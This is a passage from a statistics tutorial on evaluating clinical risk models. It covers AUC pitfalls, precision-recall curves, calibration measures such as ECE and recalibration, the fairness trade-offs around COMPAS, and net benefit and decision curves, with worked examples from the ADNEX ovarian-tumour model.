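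Pooling patients from different places can produce a high AUC even when a model cannot rank the patients within any of them. Suppose 60% of 1,000 tumours at a specialist centre are malignant, compared with 5% of 1,000 at a general clinic, and a model gives every woman the base rate of the place she attends. When a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of malignant tumours that get the higher prediction and the share of benign tumours that get the lower one. Here these are 600/650 and 950/1,350, so the AUC is 0.81. Within either place the AUC is 0.5, because every woman gets the same prediction, and a surgeon who works at only one of them learns nothing about which patient to treat. Anyone who sees an AUC from pooled hospitals, age groups or countries should therefore ask for the AUC within each.

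### The dispute over rare events

Many researchers believe that AUC makes a model look better than it is when events are rare, and that the precision-recall curve should be used instead. This curve plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (another name for sensitivity) at every threshold. The area under it is approximately the average of the PPVs at the thresholds where the model first flags each event. For the seven patients, these PPVs are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. Replacing each non-event with ten non-events with the same score leaves the AUC at 0.75 but lowers the average PPV to 0.43.

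Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for the precision-recall curve using two simulated classifiers, both with an AUC of 0.80, and a data set of 1,000 events and 10,000 non-events. One classifier tends to put events at the very top of the ranking, and the other mainly keeps them away from the bottom. The second raises 1,600 false alarms to catch half of the events. With only 1,000 non-events it would raise 160, and its ROC curve would be the same. Based on the score distributions in the simulation, a laboratory that could test only the 500 highest-scoring cases would find about 350 events with the first classifier and about 137 with the second. The area under the precision-recall curve is higher for the first classifier, even though the AUCs are equal.

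On the other side, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers of fixed skill while varying the ratio of events to non-events from 1:1 to 1:99. The AUC stayed the same and the precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting or dividing by the base rate, which is the area that random scores would get, did not remove the effect. They trace the belief that AUC flatters to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which gave no data for it. They also point out that the ROC curve conceals nothing, because anyone can calculate the PPV from a point on it and the base rate:

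PPV = base rate × sensitivity / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, define a mistake as a non-event ranked immediately above an event. They prove that correcting any such mistake raises AUC by the same amount, but raises the precision-recall area more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. The ranking of the seven patients contains two mistakes, one at 0.7 and 0.6 and the other at 0.4 and 0.3. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83. Swapping the upper pair raises the average precision from 0.76 to 0.87, while swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81.

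The choice between the two areas depends on where in the ranking mistakes matter, which can't be settled by how rare the positive cases are. A drug company that can afford to test only a few molecules needs the top of the ranking to be right. In cancer screening, where a missed case does great harm and the threshold is low, the mistakes that matter are further down, and the precision-recall area gives those the least weight. McDermott and colleagues also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups with higher base rates, because their members fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the model with the better precision-recall area improved the ranking in the first group and, in the more realistic version, worsened it in the second. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the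 effect grew as the base rates diverged.

McDermott and colleagues also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that said the precision-recall area is better for rare events, 167 of them without a citation. That claim is partly right, though. McDermott and colleagues set aside the complaint that AUC values look misleadingly high, arguing that evaluation is about comparing models. But someone deciding whether to act on a single model's predictions may well be misled by an AUC of 0.99 into thinking that most flags are correct. Their advice to use AUC for cancer screening is also weaker than it sounds. AUC is better for screening than the precision-recall area, but it doesn't give extra weight to mistakes near a low threshold either.

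The precision-recall area is no easier to act on. Van Calster and colleagues object that it ignores true negatives and mixes the quality of the ranking with an unstated judgment about how much each kind of error matters. In the worm test, MiRFinder had an area of 0.106, compared with about 0.008 for random scores. At one threshold its sensitivity and PPV were both about 25%, so a laboratory that tested some 110 candidates would find about 28 of the 111 real genes, whereas testing the same number at random would find about one. Whether the tests are worth the money depends on what each one costs, and a laboratory can use the PPV and sensitivity at the threshold to decide, but not the area of 0.106.

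Another proposed remedy is partial AUC, which uses only part of the ROC curve, such as the part with a false-positive rate below 10%. Richardson and colleagues found that partial AUC over that range could separate classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's and was still unaffected by the base rate. Restricting the range is sensible if the limit comes from the decision, such as the number of cases a laboratory can test, but often it comes from a rule such as "we must find at least 80% of cancers". Van Calster and colleagues object that the same sensitivity can correspond to very different thresholds, and so to very different views of how bad a needless operation is. For ADNEX, ignoring sensitivities below 80% gives a partial AUC of 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, or an average specificity of about 70% over thresholds that nobody has chosen. Lobo and colleagues criticize AUC for covering parts of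 the curve where nobody would operate, but they don't think partial AUC fixes its other faults, and they recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity too.

### "Acceptable", "excellent", "outstanding"

Papers often describe an AUC with a word such as "good" or "excellent". According to *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*, a study of deaths after heart attacks, the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow suggested "acceptable" for 0.7 to 0.8, "excellent" for 0.8 to 0.9 and "outstanding" above that. The same study also uses AUC to measure how much death rates differ between hospitals, and for that purpose calls anything above 0.72 "very large". An AUC of 0.80 is "excellent" in *Development and Validation of Daping Orthopedics Operative Risk Scoring System*, on hip fractures, but only "good" in *Comparative Evaluation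 of PRISM III, PIM 2, and PELOD Scores*, on children in intensive care.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found no clear origin or scientific basis for such cut-offs. They suspected that researchers aim for the cut-offs anyway, so they collected 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts. They found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. They think some researchers re-analyse their data until the AUC passes a cut-off. Journals that prefer high values could produce a similar pattern, but the pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact.

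A high AUC may also reflect a small study. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, a review of models for a complication of lung surgery, found four with an AUC above 0.90. Each came from a single hospital, with between 82 and 539 patients. A study with 30,926 patients reported an AUC of 0.71, and one with 6,236 reported 0.68.

Even an accurate AUC doesn't show whether a model is useful, as two of the invented models from the R² examples show. Acting on the eviction model, with risks of 2% and 10%, clearly beat both default policies, although its AUC is 0.68, which is "poor" on some scales. The model with risks of 30% and 90% has an AUC of 0.81, which is "excellent" on the same scales, but it changed no decisions.

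### What a high AUC supports

Any AUC above 0.5 guarantees a little. It means that at some threshold the model flags a larger share of events than of non-events. Suppose the two errors are weighted so that acting on everyone and acting on no one do the same total harm, H. Acting on the flags then does harm of

H × (1 − sensitivity + false-positive rate),

which is less than H. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold it is 0.40 × H. But this holds only at one ratio of harms, the one built into the Youden index. The further the real ratio is from that one, the less AUC says about whether the model beats both defaults.

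If a model has a high AUC on new cases but its probabilities are wrong, they are usually worth trying to correct, because the model already ranks the cases well. Multiplying the probabilities by 100 would fully repair the spoiled version of ADNEX. In practice nobody knows the right correction in advance, and estimating it takes local cases with known outcomes.

A high AUC is a good reason to test a model for allocating a limited number of places, where only the order of the cases matters. The test should use the actual number of places and count the events among the cases that would get one, because two models with an AUC of 0.80 can have very different counts, such as 350 and 137 events in their top 500 cases.

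## Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if events occur as often as its probabilities imply, and poor calibration can matter more than a small advantage in AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two heart-disease risk models on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, but NICE Framingham's probabilities were too high. Using the traditional 20% threshold, doctors would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment with NICE Framingham, and 110 with QRISK2.

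### Four levels

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that they are nested, so a model that meets one level also meets every weaker one.

| Level | What has to match | How to check it | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction and the base rate | Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23: predictions too low |
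| Weak | Also the spread of the predictions | Calibration slope | 0.93: spread about right |
| Moderate | Each predicted probability and the frequency of events among cases with that prediction | Calibration plot | Curve almost entirely above the diagonal |
| Strong | The prediction and the frequency for every combination of predictor values | Only in part, with plots for subgroups | Separate plots by menopausal status |

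The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. In the ADNEX test, 434 women had cancer and the probabilities added up to about 353, so the ratio was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.29. The average predicted probability was 40%, but 49% of the women had cancer.

The calibration intercept expresses the same error in log-odds. Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of 0.81, so the predictions would be right on average if every woman's predicted odds were multiplied by e^0.81, or 2.25. A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.25 makes them 1 to 4, which is a risk of 20%. Surgeons who operate at a predicted 10% are in practice using a threshold of roughly 20%, which treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless operation when they meant to treat it as nine times as bad.

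The calibration slope comes from a logistic regression of the outcome on the prediction:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For example, if a is 0 and b is 0.5, a predicted 90% should be 75% and a predicted 10% should be 25%. Overfitting is a common cause, because an overfitted model has learned some of the noise in its training data. ADNEX's slope is 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so there is little sign that its predictions are too extreme.

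A model can have both a poor calibration intercept and a poor slope. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of blocked coronary arteries. Researchers built it on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63. The model overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck, so comparing base rates would have suggested raising its estimates when they needed lowering.

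A model can have a perfect ratio and slope and still make large errors. Suppose it predicts risks of 20%, 50% and 80% for three groups of 100 patients, and the event occurs in 30, 30 and 90 of them, respectively. The expected and observed totals are both 150, and the slope is exactly 1. But a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 40% would treat everyone in the second group, whose true risk is 30%.

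A calibration plot shows such errors by plotting predicted probability on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis, either for groups of patients (often tenths of the sample) or as a smoothed curve. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. ADNEX's curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere, so its predictions were too low across nearly the whole range, not only on average. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve. They advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, whose p-value doesn't indicate the kind or size of the error.

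Nobody can verify strong calibration for a model with many predictors, since most combinations of values occur once or never. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) consider aiming for it counterproductive because it encourages overly complex models, and they recommend aiming for moderate calibration instead. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI for joint replacement, several studies present evidence of mean calibration as if it showed a higher level of calibration.

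### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually summarize the calibration plot with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the cases into groups, or bins, by predicted probability. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency. Then average these differences, weighting each by the number of cases:

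ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average prediction in bin − observed frequency in bin|.

For the 300 patients above, the three differences are 10, 20 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.13. If all 300 are in one bin, the differences cancel and the ECE is 0.

Bins that are too small inflate the ECE. ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091, but it would have been 0.243 with a separate bin for each of the 894 women, because each observed frequency would be 0 or 1. With all the women in one bin, it would have been 0.090, the gap between the average prediction and the base rate.

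Chance differences also raise the ECE, because absolute values can't cancel between bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, all close to 50%. Chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.04 with 10 equal bins and about 0.12 with 100. With 100,000 predictions in 10 bins, the ECE is about 0.004. Comparing ECEs from studies with different bins or sample sizes can therefore be misleading.

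*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) points out that no set of bins can both average away the noise and show exactly where the errors are, and recommends instead plotting the cumulative difference between predictions and outcomes, which requires no bins. For those who use bins, *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the best number at roughly the cube root of the sample size, or about 10 for the ADNEX test. Even with the best number, halving the estimation error takes about eight times as many cases.

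### Recalibration and its limits

The regression that gives the slope can also be used to correct the predictions. Logistic recalibration replaces each prediction's log-odds with a + b × the old log-odds, where a and b are the intercept and slope estimated from local patients. Machine-learning researchers use a similar method called Platt scaling. If there are few local patients, one can change only a, which corrects the average prediction. If there are many, one can re-estimate the whole model.

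Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX this way. The observed-to-expected ratio and the slope both became exactly 1, which was bound to happen because they used the same 894 women to fit the correction and to test it. The ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017. Its 95% interval, from recalculating the ECE on random resamples of the women, was 0.019 to 0.050, which doesn't even include 0.017. Resampling adds noise, and noise pushes the ECE up. (Recalibration also made some of ADNEX's other measures worse, a problem for anyone using them to choose between models.)

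Logistic recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the cases, so ADNEX's AUC remained 0.91. A model that ranks patients badly needs better predictors. Recalibration also can't correct a calibration curve with bends in it, because it adjusts only an intercept and a slope. For the 300 patients, the regression gives a = 0 and b = 1, so recalibration would change nothing, and the patients with a 30% risk would still have a predicted risk of 50%.

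### Why moderate calibration prevents harm

If a model is moderately calibrated, acting at one's own threshold does no more harm on average than either default policy. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proved this in 2016, and *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a short proof.

Let t be the decision threshold and let a needless action cost 1, so that a missed event costs (1 − t)/t. Take a group in which the event occurs with frequency r. Acting on everyone in the group costs 1 − r per person, and acting on no one costs r(1 − t)/t. The saving from acting is

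r(1 − t)/t − (1 − r) = (r − t)/t,

which is positive if r is above t and negative if r is below it.

1. Using the model differs from acting on no one only in the flagged cases. These all have predictions of at least t. Under moderate calibration, the event is as frequent among them as predicted, so acting on them saves something or at worst costs nothing.
2. Using the model differs from acting on everyone only in the unflagged cases. These all have predictions below t, so the event occurs in less than a fraction t of them, and leaving them alone is cheaper.

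Simeone presents a stronger result, that acting on calibrated probabilities at face value does at least as well, on average, as any other policy that uses only those probabilities.

Moderate calibration is sufficient but not necessary. The proof requires only that the event rate be at least t among the flagged cases and at most t among the unflagged ones. Both conditions are easy to check. At the 10% threshold, 72% of the women whom ADNEX flagged had cancer, compared with 20 of the 316 others, or 6.3%. ADNEX therefore beat both defaults despite its poor calibration. When a missed cancer was as bad as 16 needless operations, the threshold fell to 5.9%. The flags then did worse than operating on everyone, because the unflagged women's 6.3% risk was high enough to justify the operation.

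### What a calibrated model may lack

The guarantee is only that a model does no worse than the defaults. A model that predicts 49% for every woman in the ADNEX test is perfectly calibrated, but at a 10% threshold every woman has the operation, as she would have without the model.

A forecaster can also hide information and remain calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that experts who benefit from what the decision-maker does can pass a calibration test with some untruthful strategies. For example, suppose half the machines in a factory have a 20% risk of failure and half have a 60% risk, and the owner repairs any machine with a reported risk of at least 40%. A repair firm that reports the true risks will repair half the machines. If it reports 40% for every machine, its forecasts are still calibrated, and it gets twice as much work.

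Errors can also cancel between groups. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a decision threshold of 50%:

| | Predicted risk | Number | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

Overall, the event occurs in 80% of the people given a predicted probability of 80% and in 20% of those given 20%, so the model is moderately calibrated. Across all 100 people it makes 20 errors, compared with 50 from acting on everyone or on no one. But using the model increases errors in both groups. It makes 10 errors among the men, where acting on none would make 8, and 10 among the women, where acting on all would make 8.

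### Groups with different base rates

One remedy is to require calibration within each group, but this conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that a model should make errors at the same rate in every group. The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The predicted event is a new charge, and a medium or high score counts as a flag.

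| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of events missed | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica considered the score biased because, among defendants who faced no new charge, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to face a new charge, as the similar PPVs show.

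Both descriptions are accurate, and no adjustment could have satisfied both sides completely. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), used the identity

false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false-positive rates must also differ. With a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 70% in both groups, the base rates in Broward County would give false-positive rates of 49% and 30%.

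Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Let x be the average prediction for people who have the event, y the average for people who don't, and p the base rate in a group. If the model is calibrated in the group, its average prediction there is p:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

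The second sense of fairness requires x and y to be the same in both groups. The left-hand side is then also the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0.

Calibration within groups is useful to someone deciding whether to act because the no-harm guarantee then applies to each group. Equalising the error rates usually requires different thresholds, so the court detains some people at a lower risk than others. But calibration within groups doesn't show that a score is fair. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated in this sense, even though it ignores everything else about them. Calibration also depends on which event the score predicts. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated for new charges but not for new crimes.

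Predictions can be calibrated for each race and each sex but not for, say, older black women. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) requires approximate calibration in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. The method searches for a group and a level of prediction at which the predictions are wrong by more than some tolerance, shifts those predictions and searches again. Each shift reduces the squared error, so the process ends. The method needs enough data on every group, and someone has to specify which groups to include.

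In Hoessly's example, multicalibration by sex would replace the predictions with the true risks in the table. Every woman and no man would then be above the 50% threshold. This would improve the decisions, reducing errors from 20 to 16, but it would also make the error rates more unequal. The false-positive rate would go from 14% to 0% for men and from 50% to 100% for women.

### Measures built for decisions

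ECE doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so it can be small even when acting on the predictions does a lot of harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will have a stroke, a model predicts a 0.5% risk for all of them, and a missed stroke is as bad as 99 needless treatments. Treatment is then justified above a 1% risk. The ECE is only 0.015, but nobody gets treated, and the 20 missed strokes are as bad as 1,980 needless treatments. Treating everyone would mean 980 needless treatments and no missed strokes.

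A model with a higher ECE can still lead to good decisions. Hoessly describes a model that predicts 80% for 50 patients whose true risk is 90%, and 20% for 50 patients whose true risk is 10%. Its ECE is 0.10, almost seven times higher. Yet at a 50% threshold it leads to the best decisions possible from its predictions, and it doesn't do worse than the defaults at any threshold.

Newer measures judge predictions by the decisions they lead to. Swap regret is the amount a user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as treating whenever the predictions led to no treatment. In the stroke example, that swap would have gained as much as avoiding 1,000 needless treatments. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest swap regret over all possible decisions, with the value of each outcome scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is zero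 only for a perfectly calibrated model and never more than twice the ECE.

The stroke example is consistent with this limit. If we count the harm of a missed stroke as 1, the regret is 0.010 per patient, which is well under twice the ECE but adds up to the harm of about ten missed strokes over 1,000 patients. A small ECE guarantees only that the average loss is small relative to the worst possible error, so the total harm can still be serious when that error is a missed stroke.

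Researchers call a measure actionable if it limits the loss of anyone who acts on the predictions, and testable if a finite sample gives a good estimate of it. Bairaktari and colleagues explain why the two requirements conflict. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and users lose the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Each prediction occurs only once in any sample. With hindsight, users could have replaced each prediction with the actual outcome, reducing their loss by at least 1/9 per case however large the sample. Calibration decision loss counts this reduction as miscalibration, so it makes this perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated on any finite sample.

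Rossellini and colleagues' solution is to count only swaps that preserve the order of the predictions. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this misses some kinds of miscalibration, and instead have users round each prediction, for example to the nearest 5%, and act on the rounded number. Many cases then share the same number, so one can estimate from a sample how often the event follows it. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, builds on this idea. They prove that it limits the regret for every decision and that its estimation error is close to the lowest possible.

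Such a measure is useful for forecasts with many unknown users, such as weather forecasts. A hospital with one decision and an agreed threshold can simply check the event rates among the flagged and unflagged patients.

### Is calibration mainly for communication?

Perdomo and Recht (2025) argue in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that calibration is useful because it gives forecasts a shared meaning. Events that a calibrated source gave a 70% chance have happened 70% of the time. Beyond that, they write, "calibration doesn't mean much". They give the example of a string of random bits, half of them ones. A constant forecast of 50% for these bits is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide anything.

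A good calibration record is weak evidence that a forecaster understands what causes the events it predicts. A defensive forecaster chooses each prediction to offset its past errors, whatever the next outcome turns out to be. This provably keeps the total of a smoothed version of calibration error to at most √(2T) over T forecasts. After 10,000 forecasts, the average smoothed error is at most about 0.014, even if the forecaster knows nothing about what causes the events.

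In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) gives three reasons why calibration matters for decisions. A user who trusts calibrated forecasts does at least as well as one who does the opposite. Between two models that distinguish cases equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. And calibrated forecasts let people work out the total loss from a policy in advance. In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 3, so it is better to carry one when the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose 100 days have a 10% forecast and 100 have a 60% forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, 10 days in the first group and 60 in the second will be wet. Carrying an umbrella only on the 60% days will then give a total loss of 40 + 30 = 70, compared with 130 for always carrying one and 210 for never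 carrying one. People can calculate these totals without knowing which days will be wet.

These replies are convincing for forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones, but not for the constant forecast, and Höltgen agrees that calibration shouldn't be the only criterion. Planning ahead also requires calibration to last. Höltgen shows that a large random sample is rarely misleading about the population it comes from. If predictions are too high by 20 percentage points on average, at most 0.4% of samples of 500 will show an error below 5 points. But the next patients may come from a different population, and Perdomo and Recht stress that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

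## Computing net benefit

Net benefit counts the true positives that come from acting on a model and subtracts the false positives, at an exchange rate set by the decision threshold. For a threshold t and a test of n cases, it is

NB(t) = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among the cases with a predicted probability of at least t. Vickers and Elkin based *Decision curve analysis* (2006) on this formula, which requires only a test set and a threshold. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had suggested a similar sum in 1884.

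The weight on false positives, t/(1 − t), is the ratio of harm per false positive to benefit per true positive that the threshold t implies. Compared with acting on no one, acting on the flagged cases gains TP × benefit and loses FP × harm. Dividing the difference by n and by the benefit of one true positive gives the formula for net benefit. Net benefit is therefore measured in true positives per case, and it is always 0 for acting on no one.

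### ADNEX at a 10% threshold

At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1/9, so in the test on 894 women the three strategies compare as follows:

- Acting on ADNEX: 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.443
- Operating on everyone: 434/894 − 460/894 × 1/9 = 0.428
- Operating on no one: 0

A net benefit of 0.443 is as good as operating on 44 women with cancer in every 100 women, with no needless operations.

The gap of 0.014 between the first two strategies is easier to understand as a number of needless operations avoided. ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours an operation, but it misses 20 cancers, and missing a cancer is treated as being as bad as nine needless operations. The net result is 296 − 9 × 20 = 116 needless operations avoided, or 13 per 100 women. (Dividing the gap by the odds gives the same result.) Using ADNEX is therefore as good as operating on every woman with cancer while sparing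 13 in every 100 women a needless operation.

The gap of 0.014 is small for a model with an AUC of 0.91, partly because operating on everyone leaves little room for improvement. The highest possible net benefit is the base rate, 0.485, and operating on everyone already achieves 0.428, because half the women have cancer and a needless operation counts for only a ninth of a cancer found. Even a perfect model could add only 0.057, and ADNEX adds a quarter of that. AUC also rises when a model correctly ranks women whose risks are all far above 10%, even though surgeons would operate on all of them anyway. Some papers divide net benefit by the base rate to get a "standardized" figure. For ADNEX this is 0.91, only slightly higher than the 0.88 for operating on everyone.

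Two models can have nearly equal net benefits but lead to very different decisions. Van Calster and colleagues report a net benefit of 0.444 for the recalibrated version of ADNEX, almost the same as for the original. But their error rates imply that the recalibrated version misses 7 cancers and leads to 269 needless operations, while the original misses 20 cancers and leads to 164 needless operations. Finding 13 more cancers therefore takes 105 more needless operations, or about eight per cancer, just under the nine that a 10% threshold allows. A hospital short of operating time might well prefer the original, so a report of net benefit should include the counts of both errors.

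### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model and one for each default policy. The table below gives points on ADNEX's curve, calculated from its error rates in the other group of patients discussed earlier, where the base rate was 41%. The last column compares ADNEX with operating on everyone.

| Threshold | ADNEX | Everyone | No one | Needless operations avoided per 100 women |
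|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0 | 36 |
| 31% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 39 |
| 41% | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0 | 42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0 | 43 |

The relevant comparison is between strategies in the same row, which share a threshold. ADNEX's net benefit decreases from the top row to the bottom because each needless operation counts for more at a higher threshold. This decrease doesn't mean that the model is less useful at higher thresholds. The net benefit of operating on everyone is 0 when the threshold equals the base rate, and above that threshold operating on no one is the better default. ADNEX has the highest net benefit in every row, so on these patients it would be the best of the three strategies for any surgeon who uses one of these thresholds.

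Vickers and colleagues suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". A doctor who is most worried about missing a cancer belongs on the left, and one who is more worried about needless treatment belongs further right. They recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the full range of reasonable preferences.

A decision curve can settle questions that AUC and calibration leave open. Vickers and three co-authors give an example in a 2023 article whose title also begins *Decision curve analysis*. Two models estimated the risk of finding prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. A doctor could not tell from this which model to use, if either. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than giving every man a biopsy unless the risk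 threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would require a risk that high before agreeing to one.

### Why a model can do worse than a default

Hoessly explains a model's position on a decision curve with the event rates among flagged and unflagged cases, the two rates that decided whether ADNEX beat the defaults in the discussion of calibration. If a share s of the cases are flagged and the event occurs in a fraction PPV of them, then TP/n is s × PPV and FP/n is s × (1 − PPV). Putting these into the formula gives

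NB(t) = s × (PPV − t) / (1 − t).

The model beats acting on no one exactly when the event rate among the flagged cases is above t. Similarly, its advantage over acting on everyone is

(1 − s) × (t − event rate among unflagged cases) / (1 − t),

which is positive exactly when the event rate among the unflagged cases is below t.

In the test on 894 women, ADNEX left 35% of the women unflagged, and 6.3% of those unflagged had cancer, which gives the advantage of 0.014. In the other group, it left 43% unflagged, and only 2.9% of those had cancer, so its advantage at the same threshold was 0.034. These rates explain why ADNEX avoided 13 needless operations per 100 women in the first group and 30 in the other.

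A model that ranks patients correctly can still do harm if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a 5% risk of some event and half have a 15% risk, but a model estimates these risks at 8% and 25%. A doctor who uses a 20% treatment threshold would treat the second half, even though their true risk is below the threshold. The net benefit would be (75 − 425 × 1/4)/1,000 = −0.031, which is worse than the net benefit of 0 from treating no one.

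Another model predicts risks of 2% and 10%, which are too low. With a threshold of 4%, the doctor would leave the first half untreated, although their 5% risk justifies treatment. Using this model gives a net benefit of 0.057, compared with 0.063 for treating everyone.

Hoessly adds that a model that overestimates risk is more likely to do worse than treating no one when the threshold is above the base rate, and a model that underestimates risk is more likely to do worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below it. ADNEX underestimated risk in the 894 women, and surgeons use it at thresholds below the base rate, so it might not do better than operating on everyone.

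### Objections and replies

Anyone can calculate net benefit at any threshold, but Hoessly cautions that the result is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of the action. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes a model for cancer biopsy that has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or no one only at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Doctors usually want a biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where the model does worse than biopsying everyone. The right conclusion is therefore not to use the model, though some researchers would recommend it for the higher thresholds. To avoid this error, researchers should name the decision and fix the range of thresholds before they see the curve. If they test a model on the data used to build it, they should also correct the curve for overfitting, which they often do only for the AUC.

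People also weigh the two errors differently, so a single net benefit doesn't apply to everyone. A decision curve lets each person look up the net benefit at their own threshold. In Vickers and colleagues' hypothetical study of prostate biopsy, the model is the best strategy across the plausible range of thresholds, except below 2% or 3%. A man worried enough about cancer to have a threshold that low would do better to go straight to biopsy.

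A third complaint is that the formula ignores the burden of obtaining predictions, although ADNEX requires a blood test and an ultrasound examination. To account for this burden, Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find a single case. One divided by that number is the "test harm", which they subtract from the model's net benefit. For a doctor who would test 200 women, the test harm is 0.005, which leaves ADNEX with a net benefit of 0.438, still higher than that of operating on everyone. For a doctor who would test only 50, the test harm is 0.02, and ADNEX has a lower net benefit than operating on everyone. The break-even point is 1/0.0144, or about 69 women. This is the "test trade-off", the number of women who have to be scored for a gain equivalent to finding one more cancer. Put another way, ADNEX avoids one needless operation for about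 every eight women scored.

Limited capacity changes both the model's net benefit and the default to compare it with. Suppose surgeons can perform only 400 advanced operations on the 894 women. If they drew the 400 at random from the 578 whom ADNEX flagged, they would treat about 287 cancers and perform 113 needless operations, for a net benefit of 0.31. If they drew the 400 from all the women, which is the new default, they would treat about 194 cancers and perform 206 needless operations, for a net benefit of 0.19. The limit lowers ADNEX's net benefit from 0.44 to 0.31 but raises its advantage over the default from 0.014 to 0.115, because operating on everyone is no longer possible.

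The formula includes true negatives indirectly, though some critics object that it ignores them. The number of women with benign tumours is fixed, so every true negative is a false positive avoided. Van Calster and colleagues also point out that the harm of a false positive is the difference between operating on a woman with a benign tumour and leaving her alone. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish net benefit for the treated from net benefit for the untreated. The latter starts from true negatives and subtracts missed events, weighted by (1 − t)/t. For ADNEX it is (296 − 9 × 20)/894 = 0.13, the same 13 needless operations avoided per 100 women, so using this version doesn't change which strategy is best.

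### Confidence intervals

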